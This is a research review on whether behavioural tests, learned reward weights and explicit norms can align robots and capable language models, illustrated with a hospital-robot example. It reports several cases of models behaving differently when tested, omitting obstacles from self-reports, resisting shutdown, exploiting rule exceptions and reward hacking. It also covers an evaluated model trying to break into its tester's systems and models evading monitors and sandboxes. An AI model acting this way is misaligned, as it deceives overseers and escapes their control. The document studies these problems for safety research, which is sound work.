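Every kind of question in the table except the last asks the robot to report on itself, so the proofs work only if its answers are true. Brown and colleagues say that a rational agent can answer any question about its policy or values, but that does not mean it will answer truthfully. A short test is possible because the robot is assumed to be rational, but a rational robot maximises its own reward. If robots that pass go to work and robots that fail are retrained, a misaligned robot therefore has a reason to give whatever answers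 let it pass. Robot B, for example, could say that it prefers the dry path and then wade through the water.

Watching the robot instead of asking it helps only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines robots and language models that can detect cues that they are being tested. If two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout a test but different behaviour elsewhere, the test results have the same probabilities under both. No analysis of those results can then tell the objectives apart, even if more questions of the same kind are added.

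The proof is short because it assumes that two such objectives exist. No such pair exists for Brown and colleagues' robots, because a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of known features cannot treat a test differently unless one of the features indicates a test. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies to the robot on the ward depends on which assumption fits it better.

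In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a robot has to cross lava on a grid. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. A robot that takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails, and a risky shortcut when it doesn't, would pass every test. A tester who removed the guardrails from half the test layouts would catch this robot, but would first have to realise that the guardrails are its cue.

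A formula limits how much such a robot can change its behaviour:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 · I)

The difference is the largest gap between testing and use in the probability of any set of actions. I measures how much the robot's observations reveal about whether it is being tested or used. It ranges from 0, if they reveal nothing, to about 0.69, if they always reveal which. At I = 0.02, the gap is at most 20 percentage points, while at 0.5 or above the formula allows any difference. Realistic tests therefore provide better evidence than artificial ones. The two environments in Brown and colleagues' theorem are very artificial, since a robot in a hospital corridor never has to choose between standing still forever and gambling on the best and worst places in the world.

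To show that such behaviour is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt clearly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal is less explicit. Ordinary training on examples was enough. The experiment does not show that models learn to do this by themselves.

Evidence from much stronger models is more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the language model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work, which affects whether testers can rely on a model's reports about itself. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned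 that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers some evidence that a model can not only recognise a test but also change its behaviour because of it. The post describes a task that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may also have read the line as a hint to behave well rather than as a reason to hide something. In either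 case, the 7% result would mislead a tester, because the model takes the shortcut about five times as often without the line.

Testers who examine the network inside the robot instead of its answers run into limits on computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) surveys proofs that checking even simple properties of common kinds of neural network is NP-complete, and that it is much harder for one type of transformer, the design behind most language models. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes cases in which no program could settle the question from cases in which a program could, but might take impossibly long. These results concern the worst case, so designers can still build systems that are easy to check, as Brown and colleagues do by restricting rewards to weighted sums of known features.

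A hospital could also compare the robot's logs from ordinary nights with what the nurses would have wanted it to do. Real shifts give the robot fewer cues to exploit than tests do. But they seldom include the emergencies that matter most, and a mistake may already have harmed a patient by the time it appears in the log.

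## Does agreement on a task amount to shared values?

A test of a robot's objective covers only the goals the tester thought to include. If a robot and a nurse agree on how to weigh those goals, many robotics researchers would call them aligned. A norms researcher could object that agreeing about deliveries does not amount to sharing values.

Norms researchers treat values as applying across situations and belonging to societies as well as individuals. In robot studies, values are usually weights on the goals of one task, and the experimenter often sets them. Yuan and colleagues did this in the scout game, regardless of what the commanders personally cared about.

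Task weights have advantages over general values. Yuan's team knew the true weights, so they could measure the scouts' errors, and commanders could correct them. It is harder to measure how far a robot is from understanding "security". The same general value can also support opposing positions. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* gives the example of a polluting factory, which one person defends because jobs are good for the community and another opposes because pollution is bad for it. Both appeal to the good of the community, so a robot that shared that value could side with either.

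Weights learned on one task may not help with the next. A robot that has learned to balance speed against resources on deliveries has not learned whether to wake a patient for a routine blood test. General values allow inferences about new tasks. A nurse would expect a new colleague who cares about patients' rest to let the patient sleep if the test can wait, even if the two had never discussed blood tests.

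### A goal missing from the list

Task agreement can also fail within a single task. Suppose a robot and a nurse both give speed a weight of 0.7 and resources a weight of 0.3. The nurse also gives a weight of 0.5 to disturbing patients, which is not among the robot's features. They compare two routes, where higher scores are better:

| | Speed | Resources | Disturbing patients | Robot's total | Nurse's total |
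|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 8 | 5 | −4 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Route B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The robot takes route A and the nurse prefers route B, although they agree completely on the two goals they share. A fairly small weight on the missing goal is enough to make them disagree, since the nurse prefers route B whenever the weight on disturbing patients is above 0.175.

A roboticist could add the feature. A norms researcher would answer that someone has to think of it first, and that asking what patients' wellbeing requires is a good way to find it. Norms researchers face the same difficulty, though, because a designer who defines "rest" by noise alone will miss the effect of light.

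### When should a robot disobey?

A missing feature does more damage if the robot may overrule the nurse. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to follow it. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot shares the person's reward but has to infer the weights. Its "autonomy advantage" is the expected reward it gains by using its own judgement:

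Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A blindly obedient robot always has an advantage of 0. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot with a correct model never has a negative advantage. This robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it gains by treating some orders as mistakes. For example, a self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. When a person makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more, but it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence of what the person wants.

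The proof assumes that the robot has the right features. If the nurse orders route B, the ward robot detects only a slower route that saves no resources. No positive weights on speed and resources would make route B the better choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes route A, even if the nurse repeats the order. Under the nurse's full set of weights, the robot's autonomy advantage is 5.1 − 6.4 = −1.3.

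In simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than those with the correct model and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while it checks its model. For each order, the robot finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have obeyed using those weights. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

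Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how the check can fail. Suppose the ward robot represents driving past a room slowly and quickly as the same action, and always does it quickly. It predicts the nurse's orders perfectly during the trial, but afterwards it drives quickly past every room.

Carey's main example is a robot with a sign error in its reward function. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. Because of the error, the robot expects the risky action to be worth 54 when it is actually worth −50. It takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and ignores an order to shut down because it expects to gain more by continuing. Learning more about the person would not help, because the robot would put that knowledge into the same faulty formula.

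If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can stop it in time, unless the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the order works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is unreliable. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down, and if the reward only makes up for what the robot loses by stopping, it will avoid the button for the slightest benefit. Carey argues for a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. These are constructed games, so they show that a robot that learns values can stop deferring, but not how often it would.

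### Noticing what the robot cannot explain

Robots can sometimes detect that their features are inadequate. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this with the rationality coefficient β from the Boltzmann model. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but their robot estimates it together with the weights. If β is high for some set of weights, those weights explain the person's behaviour well. If β is low for every set, the person looks irrational however the robot interprets them, which suggests that the robot's features are inadequate.

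Twelve people guided a robot arm that was carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's features included the laptop on the table but not the person's body. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in all weights. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred from them that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

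The ward robot could make the same mistake if route B scored 6 for resources instead of 5. The nurse would still choose route B for the patients' sake, but the robot could now explain the choice by lowering its weight on speed from 0.7 to below 0.5. It would then favor saving resources over speed everywhere, even in empty corridors.

In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot while it moved. When a correction concerned something outside the robot's features, a robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β, and it did no worse on corrections it could explain. Estimating β made the robot learn less from corrections it could not explain, but did not teach it what people wanted.

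This result complicates the advice to add more features. A robot with more features is more obedient, but Bobu and colleagues warn that it is also more likely to find some explanation for whatever a person does. It then needs much more, and more varied, evidence to detect that all its explanations are wrong.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot knows that it is missing a feature, it can ask a person to teach that feature directly, as *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away, and the robot learns a score that falls along the path. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) found that a robot that knew some features and learned the missing one this way generalised better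 than one that learned its reward from raw data. The results were less clear when novices taught all the features in a simulation. A feature like dignity would also be hard to teach by moving a robot's arm.

A robot that adds a feature whenever it is confused may collect near-duplicate features. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a missing feature from an existing one that needs more training because it does not work in a new setting.

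*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the problem of features that change together. Pulling a robot's arm away from a laptop also pulls it away from the cup beside it. If the person moves only the laptop and the robot repeats the same motion, the cup cannot be why they made the change. One of the paper's models learned the right feature from such edits, while none could learn it from corrections to the robot's path. The researchers provided the edits themselves and have not yet tried the method with users.

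People can also tell a robot what it is doing wrong. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a 2026 paper from MIT and New York University, a language model edits the robot's features in response to complaints. When someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, the model adds the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Twelve people corrected robots over five stages as the objects on the table changed, and they rated this method significantly better at understanding their intent than two alternatives.

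Broadening "laptop" to "electronics" is a step from a task goal towards a general value. But the language model uses common sense to make that step, and the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The experimenters assigned participants their preferences, so the study did not test such cases.

Even if a feature is on the robot's list, people may forget to demonstrate it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady the features they are attending to. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, new demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot named the feature, and the gain was small (about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale). *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal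 to choose which preferences to ask about. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they could help with a goal the nurse forgot to show only if it was on that list.

Even with a complete list, the robot may be unable to tell what the nurse cares about. Suppose the ward robot knows about disturbance but not whether the nurse cares only about that or only about resources. Route B is the better choice in the first case, and both routes are equally good in the second. If the robot initially considers the two cases equally likely and sees the nurse choose route B, it can be only 67% sure that the nurse cares about disturbance, even if it assumes the nurse is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that inverse reinforcement learning has this kind of limit on confidence whenever every action that is best for one goal is also best for another.

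### When the machine knows more than the person

All these methods need a person who can tell when something is wrong. Yuan and colleagues estimate that their scouts' planning problem had about 10¹²⁶ possible lines of play, a thousand times as many as chess. Their estimate for the commander's feedback is about 10¹⁶. The commanders could still give useful answers because they knew all the goals that counted and had to judge only three routes at a time.

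A much more capable machine might propose a plan whose harm the person cannot foresee. If route A wakes patients on another floor and the nurse never finds out, the nurse will accept it. The robot would treat that acceptance as evidence that its weights are right, and it would receive no unexplained correction to reveal the missing feature. Under Milli and colleagues' theorem, a machine with a correct model has more to gain from overruling a person who makes more mistakes. The case for disobedience is therefore strongest when the person is least able to check the model.

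The machine may also change the values it is trying to learn. McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous agents' actions may shape how human values develop. Suppose the ward robot always explains its routes by the minutes they save and never mentions the patients they wake. If the nurse's weight on disturbance gradually falls from 0.5 to below 0.175, the nurse will come to agree with the robot on route A, but only because the nurse's values have changed. Yuan's experiment could not detect such an effect, because the commanders' weights were part of their mission.

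Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. A system that uses only his initial preferences will not convert him, but if he already believes the theories, it will keep showing them to him forever.

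Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each definition either allows influence that people would not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe both unwanted influence and a welcome change in preferences. For example, the nurse might care less about disturbance after learning how long patients wait in pain, and the weights alone would not distinguish this change from manipulation.

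When the whole ward has publicly stated a value, colleagues and patients can ask why the nurse's choices no longer fit it. This offers some protection, but less if the same machine advises everyone on the ward.

### Evidence from other tasks

Experiments on transfer could show whether general values achieve anything that task weights cannot. *GIFT* (2026) describes a robot that infers the intent behind demonstrations and applies what it learns to new objects. The robot did better than methods that compare objects by appearance or description, across four tabletop tasks and more than 50 unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence of transfer between objects, but not of transfer to new kinds of task, because all the tasks were of one kind. Brown and colleagues' two-environment theorem does not cover that case either.

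A better experiment would use nurses' own priorities instead of assigned ones. A robot would learn how a nurse handles deliveries, then predict the same nurse's choices in tasks with different features, such as scheduling cleaning or deciding whom to wake for a blood test. One version of the robot would infer how the nurse ranks general values and apply that ranking to the new task, using other nurses' judgements of what each value means there. Another would learn each task from scratch, and a third would assume the nurse has average priorities.

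If the first version predicted choices better than the third and needed fewer questions than the second, there would be good reason to include general values in the robot's model. If it did not, norms researchers would lose their best argument against task weights, and roboticists could reasonably concentrate on learning each task well. Some choices should involve a consideration that nobody has mentioned to the robot, to test whether it raises the issue before the nurse objects. The experiment should also include nurses with unusual priorities, because a robot that simply assumed common opinion could do well with everyone else.

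## Can explicit values and norms govern highly capable learned AI?

A robot that had learned a nurse's general values would still need a way to act on them. Norms researchers store values and rules as formulas, which a designer can read and change. The most capable AI systems are neural networks. Their developers shape their behavior mainly by further training, which leaves no list of values to edit. Some norms researchers think explicit rules could govern even these systems, although they also describe many of the obstacles.

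### Norms as limits, values as aims

Sileno and Zurek write that "remarkably little" of the research on normative systems has carried over into AI alignment. To align a model, developers fine-tune it, steer its internal activity or give it written principles. Sileno and Zurek think developers mostly treat alignment as an engineering problem and lack a general theory of how to regulate behaviour.

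In their own model, norms are constraints and values are objectives. A norm gives a yes-or-no verdict, because conduct either complies with it or violates it. A value gives a matter of degree. Together, the norms in force mark out a region of acceptable conduct, and the agent looks for the best action inside it:

best action in state s = the action a with the highest v(s, a), among those acceptable in s

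Here v combines the agent's scores for all its values. Suppose the ward robot scores a fast trip at 9, a slow trip at 6 and waiting until morning at 2. The night-time speed limit rules out the fast trip, so the robot drives slowly. Because the limit is a constraint, no gain in speed can outweigh a violation, whereas a large enough gain could in a weighted sum.

A designer also has to decide what happens when no rule applies. Under a permissive default, the robot may do anything the rules do not forbid, including taking a shortcut through an operating theatre if nobody thought to prohibit it. A restrictive default allows only what the rules permit or require, so the robot may not steer around a spill unless a rule covers it. The choice matters more for a more capable agent, because it will find more actions that its designers did not anticipate.

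Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. A robot might be required to stay out of isolation rooms and to answer every emergency call, so it can't follow both rules when a patient in isolation calls for help. Sileno and Zurek use values to choose which rule to override, for example by allowing an override only when it prevents enough harm.

They also separate complying with a norm from endorsing it. An agent complies if its conduct satisfies the norm. It endorses the norm if the required conduct also meets the minimum it accepts for its own values. Suppose the robot's minimum is 5 for both promptness and rest. If a slow trip scores 3 for promptness and 8 for rest, it meets one minimum, and the speed limit is weakly acceptable to the robot. If the trip scores 3 and 4, it meets neither, and the limit is strongly unacceptable. The robot could drive slowly in both cases, and a nurse watching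 could not tell the difference. But a robot that complies without endorsing the limit has more to gain from any exception.

Sileno and Zurek offer a conceptual sketch and report no experiments.

### What explicit rules offer

Explicit rules are transparent and produce consistent results, though a large collection of them becomes hard to maintain. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* gives the example that doctors must not share a patient's records without consent. By contrast, in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) points out that nobody can say with confidence what an agent has learned from penalties alone. The agent may favour some norms over others, or be ready to break one deliberately.

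Rules can also state priorities in advance. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that an agent needs stated priorities however well it predicts the world. An agent may be able to predict what might happen if it enters the isolation room, but it can't determine from that prediction whether preventing infection matters more than answering the call. Sifakis therefore wants to combine learned perception with symbolic reasoning about norms and values.

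The other advantage is that rules about what agents may do, and who may overrule them, can apply to agents from different makers without retraining any of them. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that alignment becomes partly a question of organisation when many language-model agents work together. Agents that manage a city's traffic might put efficiency before fairness and so worsen inequality.

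### Counting paths and supplying numbers

Barez and Torr concede that their version of the path-average measure was untested and that listing every path in a large world is intractable. For example, an agent that can take any of 100 actions at each of 50 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths.

A defender can reply that nobody needs to list them. A program can instead sample paths, as Sierra and colleagues do, or check each action as the agent proposes it. The agent can also learn from experience how many violations tend to follow an action. But sampling works poorly for rare disasters. If a disaster happens on one path in a million, a sample of 20,000 paths has only about a 2% chance of including it.

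Scoring actions is also difficult. Serramia and colleagues need a judgement of each regulated action against each value, but a language model's next action could be almost any message or program. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* adds that a utility function must cover exceptions, combinations of values and the passage of time. For example, scoring each trip separately would miss that someone who cares about the environment might drive to work in a storm and make up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend.

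Sileno and Zurek answer that values need not be numbers, since an agent can work with a partial ranking of the options. Norms require even less, because a prohibition only has to separate permitted options from forbidden ones. This answer works for limits on the agent's behavior, but it doesn't supply the objective that the agent pursues within them. In a highly capable system, that objective will probably come from training.

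### Who recognises harm?

A program cannot apply the rule "do not harm patients" to a camera image until something turns the image into a fact that the rule mentions. For this step, Alcaraz suggests using simple tests where possible, such as comparing a taxi's speed with the limit, and other AI systems where not. The thesis describes extracting symbols from continuous environments as a long-term problem in AI.

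No instrument can detect harm or deception the way a speedometer detects speeding, so a learned model has to judge them. That model may have the same kinds of hidden flaws that the rules were supposed to guard against.

The best reply is that a recogniser has a narrower job than the agent, so developers can test it separately on cases that people have labelled. However, a low error rate in these tests can be misleading. Suppose a recogniser misses one harmful plan in 100, and a capable agent considers 500 harmful plans that all score higher than any safe one. About five will get past the recogniser, and the agent will choose one of them. Searching for the highest score is enough to find the recogniser's mistakes, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anybody.

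### Making an exception come true

Even with perfect recognition, an agent can exploit gaps in the rules. In a thesis, Alcaraz studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent makes an exception to a norm apply so that it doesn't have to obey the norm. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go outside. In a version of Pac-Man by Neufeld and colleagues, the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when it is next to an orange one. Since eating ghosts earns points, the player has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

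Highly capable models can be very persistent in looking for a way around an obstacle. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave one model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

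Defenders of explicit rules can point out that training has the same weakness. Agents often earn a reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A gap in a written rule is at least visible once somebody finds it, and a designer can close it in one place. This is an advantage when mistakes do little harm, but it helps much less when the first exploit does irreversible harm.

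### No weights or beliefs to read

Some methods for checking a robot's values require its reward weights, and a BDI agent stores its beliefs as statements. A trained network instead contains billions of numbers, none of which is labelled with a value such as "patients' rest". Researchers have therefore relied heavily on the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

That evidence is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. This matters because people need to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards, as Taylor, Heitmann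 and colleagues explain in *Loss of Oversight*.

Norms researchers can reply that societies also enforce norms without reading their members' minds. A hospital can check a robot's actions against its rules without knowing what is going on inside the robot. But this can show only that the robot complies with the rules, not that it endorses them. It also requires a monitor that can recognise violations from actions alone, and the institute found that recent models more often evaded such a monitor when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes.

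### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz combines explicit norms with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent resembles Pinocchio, who pursues rewards, and a symbolic judge plays the part of Jiminy Cricket. In one example, a self-driving taxi learns to pick up customers:

1. A program turns each situation into facts, such as "the taxi has stopped on the road" and "there is a car park nearby".
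2. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts into arguments. The taxi company's avatar argues that a taxi may stop on the road. The police avatar replies that this taxi could have used the car park.
3. For each norm, the judge combines the avatars' arguments into a graph and works out whether an exception applies. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If the taxi broke a norm that still applies, the judge reports a violation.
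4. The taxi learns to estimate both the reward and the number of violations that will follow each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

Suppose a customer is waiting by the road in a 50 km/h zone, close to a car park:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
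| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. If the designer had instead subtracted a penalty for each violation, the taxi would have stopped on the road with any penalty below 40 points. Keeping the two estimates separate means that nobody has to guess how large the penalty must be.

Alcaraz tested this with a taxi on a grid of 100 squares and three norms: stay off the pavement, do not speed and do not stop on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi broke no norms and scored 77 of the 79 points it could earn without a violation. It also learned to obey when a simulated human operator cancelled the exception that allowed speeding. A version that tolerated one violation cut across the pavement and scored higher.

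In another version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. The taxi again broke no norms and earned the maximum of 140.5 points. It did so by waiting until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as late and was allowed to speed. Under the game's scoring rules, speeding all the way to the destination gained it only about 4.5 points. A designer who looked only at the score and the number of violations would have seen a perfect result.

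Alcaraz then developed three ways to discourage norm avoidance. All three treat an agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. The simplest method first minimises violations, then minimises the breaking of norms whose exceptions the agent caused, and then maximises reward. The second method also favours a fully compliant route to a goal when there is one. The third lets the agent benefit from an exception it caused while properly pursuing another goal.

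| Method | Desired behaviour, out of six cases |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 |
| Simplest method | 4 |
| Method that favours compliant routes | 5 |
| Method that allows for other goals | 6 |

In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is running late. The agent that maximises reward waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds. All three methods make it leave on time. The last two methods differ in another case, which depends on a moral judgement. An agent shares energy with its neighbours, and using less itself then allows it to buy more from the national grid. Alcaraz thinks the agent should be free to do both, but acknowledges that others may disagree.

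These are tiny worlds in which the result of every action is certain. The last two methods also need a designer to label the agent's goals. The responsibility test covers only one agent at a time, so two agents could each trigger the exception that the other needs.

### Learning the exceptions

People still have to write the avatars' arguments. To reduce that work, Alcaraz presents ARIA, an algorithm that learns exceptions from past decisions. It starts with a conclusion, adds attacks between arguments one at a time, and favours the graphs that best predict those decisions.

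On six standard datasets, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. That lead comes from a single dataset on heart disease. Without it, the support vector machine averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. The six datasets cover subjects such as votes, wines and medical diagnoses, so they show that ARIA can classify but not that it can learn norms. A test more relevant to norms used 200 choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a driverless car should hit. ARIA correctly predicted 98.4% of the test cases, and its explanation for one choice was that the pedestrians it spared were crossing legally.

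Alcaraz evaluated the parts of the pipeline separately, so the results do not show that a taxi could learn exceptions from data and then obey them. The experiments also used only a basic learning algorithm, not the deep networks that more capable systems use.

The design also complicates inspection. After training, the operator can remove the avatars, which protects the stakeholders' private information, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident to see which norms applied. Without the avatars, however, the taxi drives by its learned estimates and no longer uses the rules. Anyone can read the arguments used to train it, but they do not guarantee what it learned.

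### Checking each choice

An alternative is to keep the rules in place while the system runs. Alcaraz describes a design by Neufeld and colleagues in which a symbolic supervisor works out which actions are legal, and the learned agent may choose only among those. This design implements Sileno and Zurek's idea of an acceptable region.

The supervisor can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a robot might legally enter a one-way corridor just before a night-time ban on the corridor begins, and then have no legal way to leave. When no action is legal, the agent has to pick an illegal one, but it has never learned which violations are worse. The Pinocchio taxi handles delayed violations better because it learns to expect them.

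Getting the facts right is harder than resolving the arguments quickly. Once it had the facts, Alcaraz's program took about six milliseconds to resolve a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, so speed is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that restricting a learned agent's choices can help. Alcaraz cites GALAD, an agent by Ammanabrolu and colleagues that plays text-based games and is restricted to socially beneficial actions by language models trained on social common sense. GALAD behaved harmfully 25% less often than agents using existing alignment methods and improved on the best previous task performance by 4%. But its restrictions come from learned models, so this result doesn't show that formal norms would do the same.

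### Societies of language-model agents

Zeng and colleagues arrange the values for such societies in three levels: universal ethics, the values of a country or industry, and those of an organisation. Higher levels constrain lower ones, so a hospital could set its own balance between speed and quiet, for example, but could not waive a national rule on patient safety. The scheme leaves out individual values, so it gives no guidance when two patients on the same ward want different things.

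Agents might also develop norms instead of receiving them. In EvolutionaryAgent, a system Alcaraz reviews, a simulated observer uses questionnaires to assess how well language-model agents fit the prevailing norms. Those that fit best are more likely to pass on their traits. This lets the agents follow norms as they change, but it also rewards whatever the observer approves of. An agent that answers well may still act differently from what its answers suggest.

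Online institutions like those Noriega and colleagues propose look better suited to capable agents, because they don't require access to an agent's internal workings. But such an institution governs only what passes through its platform, and the model in AISI's impossible test used a service outside AISI's systems. A hospital would therefore need secure barriers as well as good rules.

Shared technical standards do not solve this either. Sifakis notes that the protocols companies use to connect agents let them communicate, but do not specify what they should communicate or ensure that their interactions are reliable. Evidence about whole societies of agents is still scarce. Zeng and colleagues drew on more than 200 publications and found few studies that specifically addressed value alignment among groups of language-model agents.

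### A written code and a formal ranking

Companies that build language models can also write down the conduct they want in ordinary language and train models to follow it. Microsoft published a draft of such a document, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The 37-page draft covers the company's own models (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

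THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. The company plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

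A formal ranking could put the same values in the same order, but it would differ in how it is applied. Suppose a robot carrying a painkiller reaches a locked door, and it knows the code because it once saw a nurse enter it. Using the code might count as working around the rules, or as ordinary access for a robot that works on the ward. The written priorities cover what to do if the task conflicts with the rules, but not whether this is such a conflict. The robot's answer would depend on what its network had learned in training.

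A formal system might instead contain the rule "enter only rooms for which there is a recorded permission". If no permission is recorded, entering is unacceptable, and anyone who applies the same rules to the same facts gets the same result. Similarly, value-based argumentation normally gives each ranking of values exactly one set of accepted arguments. But in the civility game, the same ranking led to different norms depending on the numbers attached to it. A formal system therefore determines a result only after somebody has specified the facts, the labels and the way to combine them, as well as the rules or ranking.

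That certainty makes the formal robot inflexible. If the nurse calls "come in!" from inside the room, the robot will stay outside until somebody updates the record, whereas a language model would probably understand. Written codes are therefore better suited to the many situations that nobody can list, with formal rules reserved for the few requirements that designers can define precisely. Accepting a shutdown signal is a good candidate for a formal rule, although designers would still have to decide whether a model that starts a second copy of itself has accepted shutdown.

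### Testing whether formal rules add safety

To find out whether formal rules make a capable model safer, researchers could give the same simulated hospital work to four versions of one language model:

| Version | Training | Check on each action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Written code | None |
| B | Written code and violation reports from a symbolic judge | None |
| C | Written code | Symbolic rules |
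| D | Written code | A second language model that reads the written code |

The comparison between C and D matters most. If C broke fewer rules than A but no fewer than D, the benefit would come from having a second check, not from the formalism. The comparison between A and B would show whether symbolic judgements improve training.

People who have not seen the formal rules should decide what counts as a violation, since otherwise B and C would have an advantage by definition. They should also count the tasks that each version fails needlessly, because a system that blocked every action would prevent all violations but complete no tasks. The researchers would need about 2,300 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 2% to 1%. The tasks should look like ordinary work, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

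Version C should do the tasks twice, once with facts that people supply and once with facts from a learned recogniser. If it is safe only with the facts people supply, better rules will not help until recognition improves.

The researchers should also include exceptions that a model can trigger for its own benefit, and vary how many plans it may consider before acting. If extra planning increased violations as steeply in C as in A, formal rules would offer little protection against stronger optimisers. In some trials, several agents should work together and be able to trigger exceptions for one another. In others, the hospital should change a rule overnight. C ought to follow the new rule at once, while A might need retraining or new instructions.

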